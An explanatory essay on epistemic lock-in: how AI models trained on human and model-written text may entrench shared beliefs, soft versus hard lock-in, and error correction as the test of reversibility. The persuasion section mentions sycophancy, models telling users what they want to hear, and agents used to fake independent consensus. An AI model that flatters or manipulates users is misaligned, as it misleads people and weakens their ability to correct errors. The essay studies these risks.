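# Soft and Hard Epistemic Lock-In and the Conditions for Reversibility

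## How shared beliefs settle and where AI enters

Epistemic lock-in occurs when a society's shared beliefs have settled so firmly that they persist whether or not they are true. Lock-in is soft if the society could still undo it with the people, records and institutions it has, and hard if nothing within the society would undo it. The subject has drawn new attention because a very large number of people now take their questions to a handful of AI models. Developers train those models on text written by people and, increasingly, by earlier models.

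### How people come to share a belief

Most beliefs rest on testimony, meaning that somebody says or writes that a thing is so and others take their word for it. People know even their own date of birth this way. Very few beliefs come from direct observation, such as walking to the river and seeing that a bridge has collapsed. People also form beliefs by copying what others do. A newcomer who sees everyone in town boiling the tap water will start boiling it too, and may come to believe that the water is unsafe although nobody ever said so. For questions that are too hard or too expensive to judge alone, people turn to institutions such as courts, newspapers, universities and medical regulators, whose staff check the answers for everyone else.

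This reliance is sensible, since someone who believed only what they had seen would know very little. But beliefs spread through testimony and copying without the observations behind them, and after a few steps it becomes hard to tell how many observations there were.

Suppose Ana reports that the bridge is out. When a bridge is out, she reports it out 80% of the time, and when a bridge is fine, she reports it out 20% of the time. Someone who had thought the chances even should now be 80% confident that the bridge is out. By evening, a hundred people in town are repeating Ana's report. A visitor who also thought the chances even, and who hears the report from all hundred people knowing they got it from Ana, should still be 80% confident. They would have repeated her report just as readily if it were wrong, so their repetition adds no evidence that the bridge is out.

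Suppose instead that two more people, each as reliable as Ana, walk to the river separately and come back with the same report. Each report is four times as likely if the bridge is out as if it is fine, so the three together make the odds 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. The visitor can then be more than 98% confident that the bridge is out, much more than if a hundred people had only repeated Ana's report.

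The walkers are valuable because their mistakes would have different causes. If all three had looked through the same fog, they might all have been wrong together, and their agreement would count for much less. An independent source is one whose errors do not derive from the belief or system that people use it to check. Independence comes in degrees. For example, a neighbor who would have kept quiet if he had seen Ana come home drunk adds a little evidence by speaking up. Independence is also hard to judge from outside, because a hundred reports sound much the same whether they come from one walk or a hundred. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that someone could exploit this by using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to create a false consensus with content that appears to come from several independent sources. The bridge example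 shows why this would work on careful readers as well as careless ones.

### Agreement, truth and persistence

A belief can be widely held for a long time without being true or well tested. For much of the twentieth century, doctors mistakenly agreed that stress and excess acid caused most stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified a bacterium that turned out to be a leading cause, but for some years few people accepted their view. True beliefs can also be lost. British naval doctors knew around 1800 that lemon juice prevented scurvy, but a century later many of their successors blamed the disease on tainted tinned meat.

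Belief convergence means only that the variety of beliefs has fallen, which is neither good nor bad in itself. Nearly everyone now believes that the Earth goes round the Sun, and nobody needs to revive the alternative for the sake of variety. The important thing about such a belief is whether people would give it up if it were false, which can't be judged from how many people hold it or how old it is.

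A concert crowd can illustrate why some beliefs last while others fade. At a concert where everyone is seated, one person stands up, the people behind him grumble, and he sits down again. Individuals come and go all evening, but the crowd stays seated. Sitting is a steady state, a condition that reproduces itself from one period to the next, and it is stable because small disturbances die out. Then several rows stand at once. The people behind them can no longer see, so they stand too and block the next rows' view, and within a minute the whole hall is standing. The crowd has passed a tipping point, a threshold at which a small further change moves a system to a different stable state. Standing is now as stable as sitting was, because anyone who sits down sees only backs. The crowd may stand all night even if everyone in it would rather sit.

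Shared beliefs can reproduce themselves in a similar way. Teachers pass on what their textbooks contain, and some of their pupils grow up to write the next textbooks. Unlike standing at a concert, though, a belief can be mistaken, and events can expose the mistake. If a town wrongly believes its bridge is sound, the bridge will eventually collapse under a truck. Events are much less likely to correct beliefs about distant, slow-moving or disputed matters, so those beliefs depend more on what other people already believe.

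The examples so far concern facts. Values are beliefs or commitments about what matters and what people owe one another, and observation alone can't settle whether the town should spend its money on a new bridge or a school. But values often depend on facts. A resident's view about the bridge will change if she learns that hardly anyone crosses it, and someone who becomes convinced that fish feel pain may change their mind about fishing. Values also influence factual beliefs, because what people care about determines which questions they pay researchers to study, whom they trust, and how much proof they demand before accepting something unwelcome. An uncorrected factual error can therefore support a firmly held value, which can in turn keep people from looking into the error.

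### How a language model is trained and how its answers reach people

A language model is a program that takes in some text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build them in stages. Developers begin by gathering an immense number of examples from across the internet, and they clean the collection, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. Next comes pre-training, which takes weeks or months. The model makes predictions about the examples, and whenever a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. The finished weights hold no library of documents. They hold patterns, and a claim that appears often in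 the text will generally leave a stronger trace than one that appears once. Repetition counts here, in other words, even when it all goes back to Ana. (Removing duplicates helps with exact copies and much less with a hundred paraphrases.)

Pre-training yields a base model, which developers then refine in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, and may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalizes those they dislike. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers can reward correct answers directly. Most questions on which societies disagree cannot be checked this way, so the training signal for them is closer to what raters like than to what is true.

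Before releasing a model to the public, developers combine it with a chat window, filters and often a connection to the web. They offer the system through their own apps or let other companies build on it, so a shop's customer service chatbot may run on another firm's system. Two services with different names can therefore use the same model, and a person who consults both to check an answer may be relying on a single source.

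AI already has a large audience. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, as reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Not all of them are looking for information, so a better measure is the survey in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, which covered nine countries including Argentina, France, Japan and the United States. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Many more encounter it without seeking it out, since 57% had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers in a search engine that week.

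In the same survey, 64% of respondents gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, while only 21% gave more reliable information. Yet 75% of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. People seem to use AI for its speed and trust what it tells them, as they mostly do with a search engine or a well-informed friend. Use also varies a great deal by subject. Simon puts the share who use AI for news at 9% across six countries, and Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information.

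### How answers return as training data

People paste model output into web pages, product descriptions and articles, sometimes after editing it, and developers collect web pages to train the next model. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 2019 to August 2026. After correcting statistically for false positives and false negatives, they estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

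In an earlier study, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. This higher figure is compatible with Visokay and colleagues' estimate because it covers only new sites, while theirs covers everything in the crawl, including pages unchanged for years.

Neither number is the share of AI text in any model's training data. Developers filter what they collect, and AI text is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the least connected part, home to small businesses and personal sites, but on 11.6% of pages in the most connected part, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. Pages that a person wrote and a model only polished also count as AI text here, although their content may be entirely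 the person's own. The figures do show that one model's output can enter the next model's training data, and that the amount that could do so is growing.

Web pages are only one such path. Developers also deliberately generate synthetic data to save human labor in post-training. The people whose preferences steer post-training may have picked up opinions from AI answers. A chat system with web access can also draw on an AI-written page while answering a question, with no training involved. Researchers have formally modeled the resulting feedback loop and studied model collapse, the degradation that can follow when successive generations of models train on model-generated text.

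### Three mechanisms that may reinforce one another

He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, observe that AI produces, mediates and receives information. A printing press or a search engine does not obviously do all three. A language model can write an essay, summarize someone else's, and later be trained on both. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest overview of what might go wrong as a result. It focuses on damage to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well, which it traces to persuasion, cognitive offloading and feedback loops.

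Persuasion covers both deliberate manipulation by people who use AI for political or economic ends and unintended effects, such as those of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experiments by Bai and colleagues, in which messages written by a language model shifted people's policy attitudes as effectively as messages written by humans. It also cites experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which conversations with AI changed voters' preferences. Unlike a human author, one model can converse with millions of people at once, so if it is wrong about something, they may all hear the same mistake.

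Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to something outside the head, as when someone saves passwords on a computer. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Yang et al., 2026) extends the idea to using outside tools, agents or institutions to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief. By that definition, people have offloaded beliefs onto priests and newspapers for centuries. Yang and colleagues argue that AI allows belief offloading in a qualitatively different way that risks cognitive decline.

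Some of the clearest experimental evidence concerns people's willingness to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer or decline difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. With advice available, hardly anyone declined, whether they had asked for it or it appeared unrequested. They were correct about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalizing errors helped, but participants with AI still declined far less often than those without it. Accuracy fell because of how the questions were chosen, so the drop is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the advice is often right. The reluctance to say "I don't know" is more worrying for epistemic lock-in, because a society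 finds gaps in its knowledge partly through people who admit to having them.

According to Yang and colleagues, feedback loops between people and AI, and between AI systems, narrow the range of ideas that both people and AI systems draw on. They say this is already making ideas more uniform and might later fragment them. A population could show both effects if people grew more alike within groups while the groups drifted apart.

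Yang and colleagues also think the mechanisms probably amplify one another. For example, someone might ask a model a medical question, get a confident wrong answer, and look no further because the question seems closed. She repeats the answer on a forum, a developer's crawler collects the post, and the next model trains on it as if it were independent human testimony. Each step is plausible, and Yang and colleagues gather evidence for each mechanism separately, but how strongly the mechanisms compound in real populations is a further question. They also believe AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, although not by default. A modest start would be a search assistant that traced a hundred news stories to a single press release and told readers so.

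## What soft and hard lock-in mean

Writers on lock-in agree that it makes something hard to change. They disagree about what that something is, how long it must last, and whether it counts if somebody could still change it. The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, uses the word for any system whose past determines or constrains its future development, which covers power stations and habits as well as beliefs. *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* uses it for dependence on AI services, and a society could depend on those heavily while its beliefs stayed open to correction. (In belief revision theory, a branch of logic, "epistemic entrenchment" has a different technical sense: a ranking of one reasoner's beliefs by how reluctantly the reasoner would give each of them up.)

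### Competing definitions

The simplest definition of lock-in is based on duration. *What is lock in*, the group Formation Research's survey of earlier definitions, defines it as a feature of the world that stays stable for a long time. This is easy to measure because a researcher only has to pick a feature, decide how much variation to tolerate, and check whether the feature stays within those bounds. The definition also counts the Great Wall of China as a lock-in, which Formation Research accepts. A worse problem is that a belief's age doesn't show whether people would give it up if it were false.

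*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies how AI models might entrench beliefs, and it defines lock-in three ways. In the introduction, lock-in means that some ideas, values or beliefs reach a "dominant and persistent position" while the alternatives become marginal or vanish. In the formal model, it means the "irreversible entrenchment" of a belief. In the conclusion, it means the entrenchment of confident false beliefs across a population, caused by feedback loops.

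These wordings cover different beliefs. The belief that the Earth goes round the Sun is dominant and persistent today, so it fits the introduction. It probably doesn't fit the model, since astronomers would abandon it given strong enough evidence against it, and it can't fit the conclusion, because it is true. Requiring falsehood also makes lock-in hard to identify, because nobody could say that a belief was locked in without first knowing that it was false, and people in a locked-in society would be badly placed to know that. Qiu and colleagues do distinguish lock-in from loss of diversity, which they treat as a weaker condition and a possible early sign of lock-in.

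*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilizations like this one but still treats things like the weather as random. If this observer gives three possible outcomes chances of 40%, 35% and 25% before an event, and 98%, 1% and 1% after it, the event has locked in the first outcome, even if that outcome takes centuries to arrive.

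Their main concern is global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than was once possible and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They rejected an earlier wording from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, in which key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". Applying that wording requires deciding whose abilities count, which is difficult if, for example, somebody has designed the relevant actors to dislike the change.

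Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition has a weakness because it treats two different cases alike. Uncertainty might fall because one person rashly imposed a best guess on everybody, or because a thoughtful society had reflected for so long that it was unlikely to change its mind, although it remained willing to.

In everyday use, "lock-in" means a state that society cannot leave. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this definition is too narrow. It excludes rulers who keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely even though they could change their minds, and he regards such cases as central.

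MacAskill is also not satisfied with calling a state locked in when it will very probably persist. A loose standard for what counts as the same state would include cases that are nothing like lock-in, while a strict one would exclude a society confined to an endless cycle of boom and bust. One event might also settle a great deal about the long run even if much still changed along the way. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence.

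MacAskill considers Finnveden and colleagues' definition the best available, but notes that it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He argues that lock-in, on their definition, is just a large amount of predictable path dependence. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future.

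That standard suits MacAskill's question of whether people today can improve the very distant future, but it is too strict for most questions about shared belief. A medical error that lasted sixty years and killed a million patients would take up a tiny fraction of civilization's lifetime, but people would still badly want to know whether society could have corrected it sooner.

### Four senses of "permanent"

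Some of this disagreement comes from the idea of permanence itself. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows in one direction. Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found 91 papers that made substantive use of either concept, about three quarters of which did not explicitly define it. At least four senses of irreversibility matter for beliefs.

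The rules by which beliefs spread may make a belief logically impossible to reverse. If all the residents of a town take their view of a bridge from somebody older and nobody ever goes to look, doubt cannot return once the last doubter dies, because there is nobody left to copy it from. The town is then in an absorbing state, which a process can enter but cannot leave by its own rules. Absorbing states are common in models but probably rare in life, because a real resident can always go and look at the bridge.

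Reversal may also be impossible with the available means. If the only records of a drug trial have burned and the patients have died, nobody can check what the trial found, even though checking is still logically possible. Buhr and colleagues describe a similar "categorical" sense of irreversibility in environmental research, for changes that nobody can undo, such as the extinction of a species.

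Reversal may instead be possible but never chosen, as with MacAskill's rulers. The same could happen without rulers if a population owned every book refuting its creed but never read any of them.

Finally, reversal may be possible but too slow to matter. The IPCC's fifth assessment report, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014), calls a changed state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes significantly longer than the change did. By that standard, a belief that took forty years to correct would count as irreversible if it had spread in two years, but not if it had spread in forty. For beliefs, it seems more useful to ask whether the correction comes in time to prevent a particular harm. If a profession takes twenty years to correct a mistaken treatment, the correction comes too late for a patient who dies of it in the fifth year.

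### The working distinction

Soft lock-in is a lasting convergence of beliefs that a society could still undo by its own means. Hard lock-in is a convergence that no process available within the society would undo on any relevant timescale, even if the belief were false. This is a working distinction, since no field has a settled standard for it, and careful people could disagree about how to classify a case.

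The words "even if the belief were false" make it possible to ask whether a belief is locked in without first settling whether it is true. They also distinguish the two societies that Finnveden and colleagues' definition does not. If its belief were false, the thoughtful society would be open to finding out and changing course, while the one living under a rash decision would not. Finding out what a society would do in such a case is a separate problem. For values, one can ask instead whether people would revise them if the factual claims and arguments behind them proved wrong.

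Hard lock-in depends on what would happen, so it includes MacAskill's rulers who could change course but never will. For the two definitions to be consistent, "could" in soft lock-in has to mean more than ability. A library that everyone ignores, for example, does not make a lock-in soft. Some people in the society must be willing to use the means of correction once they have reason to, and others must be willing to listen.

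The definition counts only processes within the society, so outside influence could still reverse a hard lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because other societies were visibly richer and happier. If nothing inside the Soviet Union would have had the same effect, their belief was in hard lock-in even though they eventually lost it. If the whole world converged on a belief, there would be no outside society to help reverse it.

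Soft lock-in also comes in degrees. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) compares a research community to a ball resting in a valley that is not the lowest in the landscape. AI that speeds up work within the existing framework makes the framework more productive, so scientists give up more by abandoning it, and the valley deepens. The lock-in is soft because they could still leave, but leaving becomes more difficult each year, and no particular level of difficulty marks the point where soft lock-in becomes hard. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that institutions could gradually become more stable without any sharp moment of lock-in.

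### Cases that strain the definitions

Almost everyone who has studied the question believes that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The belief is dominant and persistent, and mathematicians will almost certainly still hold it in a thousand years, so a purely descriptive definition makes it a lock-in. Under the working distinction, it is a soft lock-in and harmless. Since a true theorem could not have been false, it makes more sense to ask whether mathematicians would notice a hole in the accepted proof than what would happen if the theorem were false. They have noticed such holes before. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later. The theorem turned out to be true, but a correct proof took until 1976. The usual proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, and students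 work through it every year.

Qiu and colleagues use geocentrism, the belief that the Sun and planets circle the Earth, as their example of a false belief on which a population may converge. Ptolemy's version dominated astronomy in Europe and the Middle East for about 1,400 years. With hindsight the lock-in was soft, because astronomers in those societies eventually overturned it with their own observations, mathematics and instruments. This would have been hard to foresee in 1200, four centuries before the telescope. Whether correction was "available" then depends on whether one counts inventions that nobody had made yet. Counting them seems reasonable where people are free to observe and invent, but that is a judgment about the future and could easily be wrong. The answer also depends on the timescale, since geocentrism was in soft lock-in over a millennium but, for anyone alive in 1200,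 in hard lock-in over a lifetime. A claim of hard lock-in is therefore incomplete without a period of time.

Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth moves round the Sun. His book is lost, and historians know of the idea mainly from a short report by Archimedes. If no copy survives, nobody can recover the text, though scholars are sometimes wrong to think that none does. In 1906 Johan Heiberg found a lost work by Archimedes underneath the writing in a medieval prayer book. But the loss of Aristarchus's book did not lock in geocentrism, because later astronomers could still observe the sky. A lost text produces hard lock-in only if people needed it to check the belief. If an army destroys the survivors' only account of a massacre and leaves behind its own false version, nobody can observe the massacre again, and that version could last as long as anyone cares about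 the subject.

Suppose next that 90% of a country's people privately doubt the official history and none of them says so. A visitor would find complete agreement, but only public speech is locked in, because people's private beliefs have not converged. This resembles what Ord calls an "undesired dystopia", where people don't want the world they live in but the structure of their society makes it almost impossible to coordinate to change it. Such a society might stay as it is for as long as one in hard lock-in, but its people already have doubts and only need to discover that they share them. They could lose this advantage within a generation if parents are too frightened to tell their children what they think. MacAskill expects that a dictatorship with very advanced AI would more likely have no silent doubters, because its rulers could design a population that endorsed them.

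In the last case, no single belief dominates. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) tells a story, labeled as speculative fiction, in which people in 2028 choose AI reasoning agents that match their politics. Supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement have one, the far left has another, and people in the middle often use a third. Some academics and hedge funds use a fourth, which is the most accurate but also slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. The agents bet against one another on their users' behalf, and at first the accurate one wins. Its lead shrinks as all the agents come to agree on precise, near-term facts. On everything else, the less accurate agents develop worldviews that are extremely hard to test or in which the bets don't matter. The agents then compete for undecided people, who are much easier to win over than committed ones, until most people are firmly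 attached to one of the agents.

Beliefs vary a lot across this whole population, so a researcher who measured only overall diversity would find little wrong, even though belief within each group may be in hard lock-in. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists belief homogenization and belief reinforcement as separate risks, and Gooen's story has a great deal of reinforcement but little homogenization across society. Qiu and colleagues think that fitting models to each user's preferences would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Anyone making a claim about lock-in therefore has to specify the population as well as the period.

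A society of sealed groups has an advantage over a uniform society because at least one group may hold the right view and remember the reasons for it. This helps the other groups only if they accept some common way of checking claims. In Gooen's story, the groups still share one for near-term facts, so they would presumably agree that a bridge had collapsed, but they have none for the questions that divide them. The story is not evidence that any of this will happen. Its most doubtful step is that the accurate agent's early winnings earn it no lasting trust on questions nobody can test. Gooen leaves open how much of an advantage more honest AI systems would have in persuading people, and a large advantage would probably stop the groups from sealing themselves off.

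## Error correction as the test of reversibility

A society's convergence on a belief is reversible over a given period if, were the belief false, the society would probably find out and revise it within that period. "Probably" here means better than even odds, though someone deciding about a dangerous medicine might want 95%.

To apply the test, we imagine that the belief is false and change as little else as possible. For example, if a town believes its bridge is sound, we imagine a crack in the bridge but keep the inspector, her budget, the local paper and the council exactly as they are. The town passes if the inspector would find the crack and the council would close the bridge before it fell. We don't need to know whether the real bridge has a crack. If the inspector hasn't looked underneath for ten years and has no plans to, the town probably fails even if its bridge is in perfect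 condition.

### Mill, Peirce and Popper

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) against silencing any opinion, even one that a single person holds against everybody else. He thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge most subjects at all, and that the eminent men of every past generation held many opinions that later turned out to be wrong. In his view, people still do tolerably well because they can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, so people should rely on human judgment only when "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". He sharply distinguished between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it and assuming its truth in order to prevent anyone from refuting it.

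The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) that doubt is uncomfortable and that people stop inquiring once they reach a firm belief, whether or not it is true. Some settle their opinions by clinging to what they already think, which he called tenacity. This tends to fail when they notice that equally sensible people think differently. Another method, authority, works on a whole community: an institution teaches the approved doctrine, keeps people ignorant of reasons to doubt it and punishes those who do. Peirce thought that only the geological epochs had lasted longer than some of the faiths organized in this way. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and a few people always see that they would have believed something else had they grown up in another country or century. If beliefs converged worldwide, these people could compare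 their own beliefs only with those of other centuries.

Peirce also described people who adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason, and he thought their beliefs drift as taste in art does. In his view, only science settles belief by "something upon which our thinking has no effect". The crack in the bridge is an example, since it will be there whatever the town believes. But our thinking does affect an AI model that developers have trained on human opinion, at least on questions where they had nothing else to train it on.

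In *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance* (1960), Karl Popper argued that philosophers should ask how people can hope to detect and eliminate error, rather than which sources of knowledge are best, because any source can lead people astray. His answer was that people can criticize one another's guesses and, if they can manage it, their own. If a newspaper reports that the prime minister is coming home early, for example, ringing someone in the prime minister's office is a better check than tracing who told the reporter.

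Popper treated politics in the same way. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) replaced the question of who should rule with the question of how to arrange a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He thought voters are often mistaken when they dismiss a government, but they can also dismiss the next one. He quoted Pericles, who said that few people can originate a policy but everyone can judge it. By dismissing a government, citizens can remove a ruinous policy together with the people responsible for it. There is no such procedure for shared beliefs, which do not come up for a vote every few years as governments do.

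### Four steps and their arithmetic

To correct a shared error, someone has to notice it, state it, reach other people and get them to accept the correction. Mill had already said much of this. He wrote that people give up wrong opinions in response to facts only when somebody presents the facts to them, and that very few facts are clear without explanation.

In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) sets out similar conditions for trusting experts. A layperson who meets a surprising objection to accepted science might reason that, if it were any good, experts would have dealt with it by now. This reasoning works only if experts would consider an objection that deserved an answer, they would change their minds if it were good enough, and the public would hear about the change. An idea may therefore have to reach and persuade experts first and then the public. The public is also more likely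 to hear about some changes than others. Most people would soon hear if climate scientists abandoned the main outlines of their view, but they might never learn that researchers had revised the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini.

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance each year that someone notices a particular error. If someone does, there is a 0.5 chance that they point it out publicly, then a 0.4 chance that the correction reaches enough people, and then a 0.2 chance that those people accept it. The chance that the error is corrected that year is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.02. If each year is independent and has the same odds, the average wait for a correction is 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years.

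Actual waits would vary widely around that average. The chance of a correction within 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. It passes 50% in the thirty-fifth year, so by the test this convergence is reversible over 35 years but not over 20.

Halving all four chances gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.00125, and the average wait rises from 50 years to 800.

| Steps with their chance halved | Chance of correction each year | Average wait | Chance of correction within 50 years |
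|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 50 years | 64% |
| One | 0.01 | 100 years | 39% |
| Two | 0.005 | 200 years | 22% |
| Three | 0.0025 | 400 years | 12% |
| All four | 0.00125 | 800 years | 6% |
| Any step at zero | 0 | No correction ever comes | 0% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how small changes can harden a soft lock-in. A somewhat less curious public, a somewhat more timid press and somewhat busier readers might each do modest damage, but their effects multiply. One cause could also affect several steps. If people used the same AI model to research a question, write about it, choose what to read and judge what they had read, a blind spot in the model might lower all four chances at once.

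Improvements multiply too, and the step least likely to succeed has the most room for them. In the original example, making it certain that someone notices the error would cut the average wait from 50 years to 25, while making acceptance certain instead would cut it from 50 to 10.

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt leaves nothing behind, so if someone notices the error and tells nobody, the next person starts from scratch. Suppose instead that every completed step stays completed, because notes survive and libraries keep the papers. If each step takes at least a year, the average waits add up to 2 + 2 + 2.5 + 5, or 11.5 years. Halving all four chances only doubles the total, to 23 years. Real societies fall between losing all progress and keeping all of it, and good records move them toward the shorter wait.

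If any step in error correction has no chance of succeeding, the error is never corrected, however well the other steps work and however good the records are. If every step has some chance and the odds hold steady, correction comes eventually. Mill relied on something like this. He called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, and counted at least twenty outbreaks of the Reformation before Luther, all of which the authorities put down. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that people will keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a favorable time and gathers enough support to survive.

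That argument fails if the yearly chance of correction falls too quickly. Suppose the chance starts at 0.02 and shrinks by 5% every year, as witnesses die and people forget what the alternative was. It never reaches zero, but the chances for all future years add up to only 0.4, and there is about a two-in-three probability that nobody ever corrects the error. A lock-in can therefore become permanent even if correction remains possible every year.

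### A wrong count that lasted three decades

For more than thirty years, biologists believed that human cells normally have 48 chromosomes, when they have 46. Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, traces the error to Theophilus Painter, who settled on 48 in 1921 but remarked two years later that he could find only 46 in his clearest cells. At least 40 later studies agreed on 48 before anyone published the right number in 1956.

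Chromosomes were difficult to count because they were hard to make out in slices of tissue. By 1934, Russian researchers were treating cells with a dilute solution to spread the chromosomes apart. Biologists in the West discovered the technique only in 1952. Ferguson-Smith blames the delay on poor communication between East and West and on Stalin's purge of geneticists.

The technique alone did not correct the error. Tao-Chiuh Hsu, one of its Western discoverers, reported in 1952 that 91 of 124 spleen cells had 48 chromosomes and only 11 had 46, according to *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*. In *The Chromosome Number of Man*, Tjio and Levan (1956) thought that an excellent photograph of Hsu's, and many photographs other researchers had already published, fitted 46 better than 48.

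Tjio and Levan, working in Lund, Sweden, refined the technique and examined cells from four embryos. All but 4 of the 265 dividing cells they counted had 46 chromosomes. They then learned that Eva Hansen-Melander and two colleagues had repeatedly counted 46 in liver cells the previous spring. Those researchers had suspended their study because they couldn't find all 48. They took the discrepancy for a fault in their own work, so they did not publish it as a discovery.

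Peter Harper, who has written on the history of genetics, dates the discovery to December 1955 and its publication to April 1956. He attributes the long delay to the need for several technical advances and to the influence of accepted conclusions on how researchers read later results. How much each contributed is unclear, but the suspended Swedish study is strong evidence that expectation mattered, because its researchers had the right number on their slides. Once Tjio and Levan published, other researchers quickly accepted the count, and Charles Ford and John Hamerton confirmed it at once.

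Correcting the normal human chromosome count from 48 to 46 soon proved useful, although the error had seemed harmless. In May 1958, Marthe Gautier and colleagues in Paris found an extra chromosome in children with Down syndrome, for a total of 47. If biologists had still thought 48 was normal, the children's cells would have seemed to be missing a chromosome.

### Judging the test from inside

A biologist in 1940 was presumably about as sure that humans have 48 chromosomes as a biologist today is that they have 46. This makes the test hard to apply to one's own society, because a locked-in false belief can feel exactly like a true one. Levy concedes that a person who relies on experts to dismiss bad objections to good science may have the same thoughts and reasons as someone who relies on them to dismiss good objections to bad science.

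People can apply the test without inspecting how certain they feel. They can check whether anyone has tried to refute the belief lately, who would publish a refutation, and how often specialists in the field have given up something they were sure of. This evidence is useful, but it makes error correction look better than it is, because the record of past corrections contains only the errors that somebody eventually caught. Planting known errors and seeing who finds them would avoid this bias, and is one way to measure error-correction capacity in practice. But people inside the society would still have to judge the results, perhaps with the help of the institutions they were checking. They can gather evidence about whether a belief is locked in, but they may never be certain.

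Means of correction may also exist and go unused. Anyone with a biology library could have recounted the chromosomes in the published photographs. A photograph that nobody would recount adds very little capacity, but a capacity that is idle today might not stay idle. A fire brigade with no fires to fight looks much like one that would ignore the alarm. (People who doubt a belief but keep quiet are an idle resource too, and one that can come into use very suddenly.)

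Whether anyone challenges an error depends partly on the kind of error it is. Peirce insisted that an inquiry needs real doubt and does not start just because someone writes a question down. People will doubt an unsafe bridge as soon as it begins to sag, but a wrong chromosome count caused no visible trouble, so biologists had little reason to check it again. Unused means of correction therefore count for more toward reversibility when the error would have visible consequences.

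### Values without facts

The test is harder to apply to values, because there may be no fact that would make a value wrong. Peirce imagined a man who is free to make up his own mind and concludes that polygamy is immoral. The man then learns that people in an equally cultivated society find his own society's treatment of women immoral, and realizes how much accident has shaped his conscience. If morality consists only of such sentiments, it makes no sense to ask what would happen "were the belief false".

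Many values depend on factual claims, which people can check, but two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what matters. Levy, following the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright, notes that Mill thought open debate was needed above all for morals, religion and politics, and that in science, evidence could settle more questions by itself. Popper, drawing on Kant, made the related point that a person who receives a command still has to judge whether obeying it would be moral, however exalted the authority that issued it.

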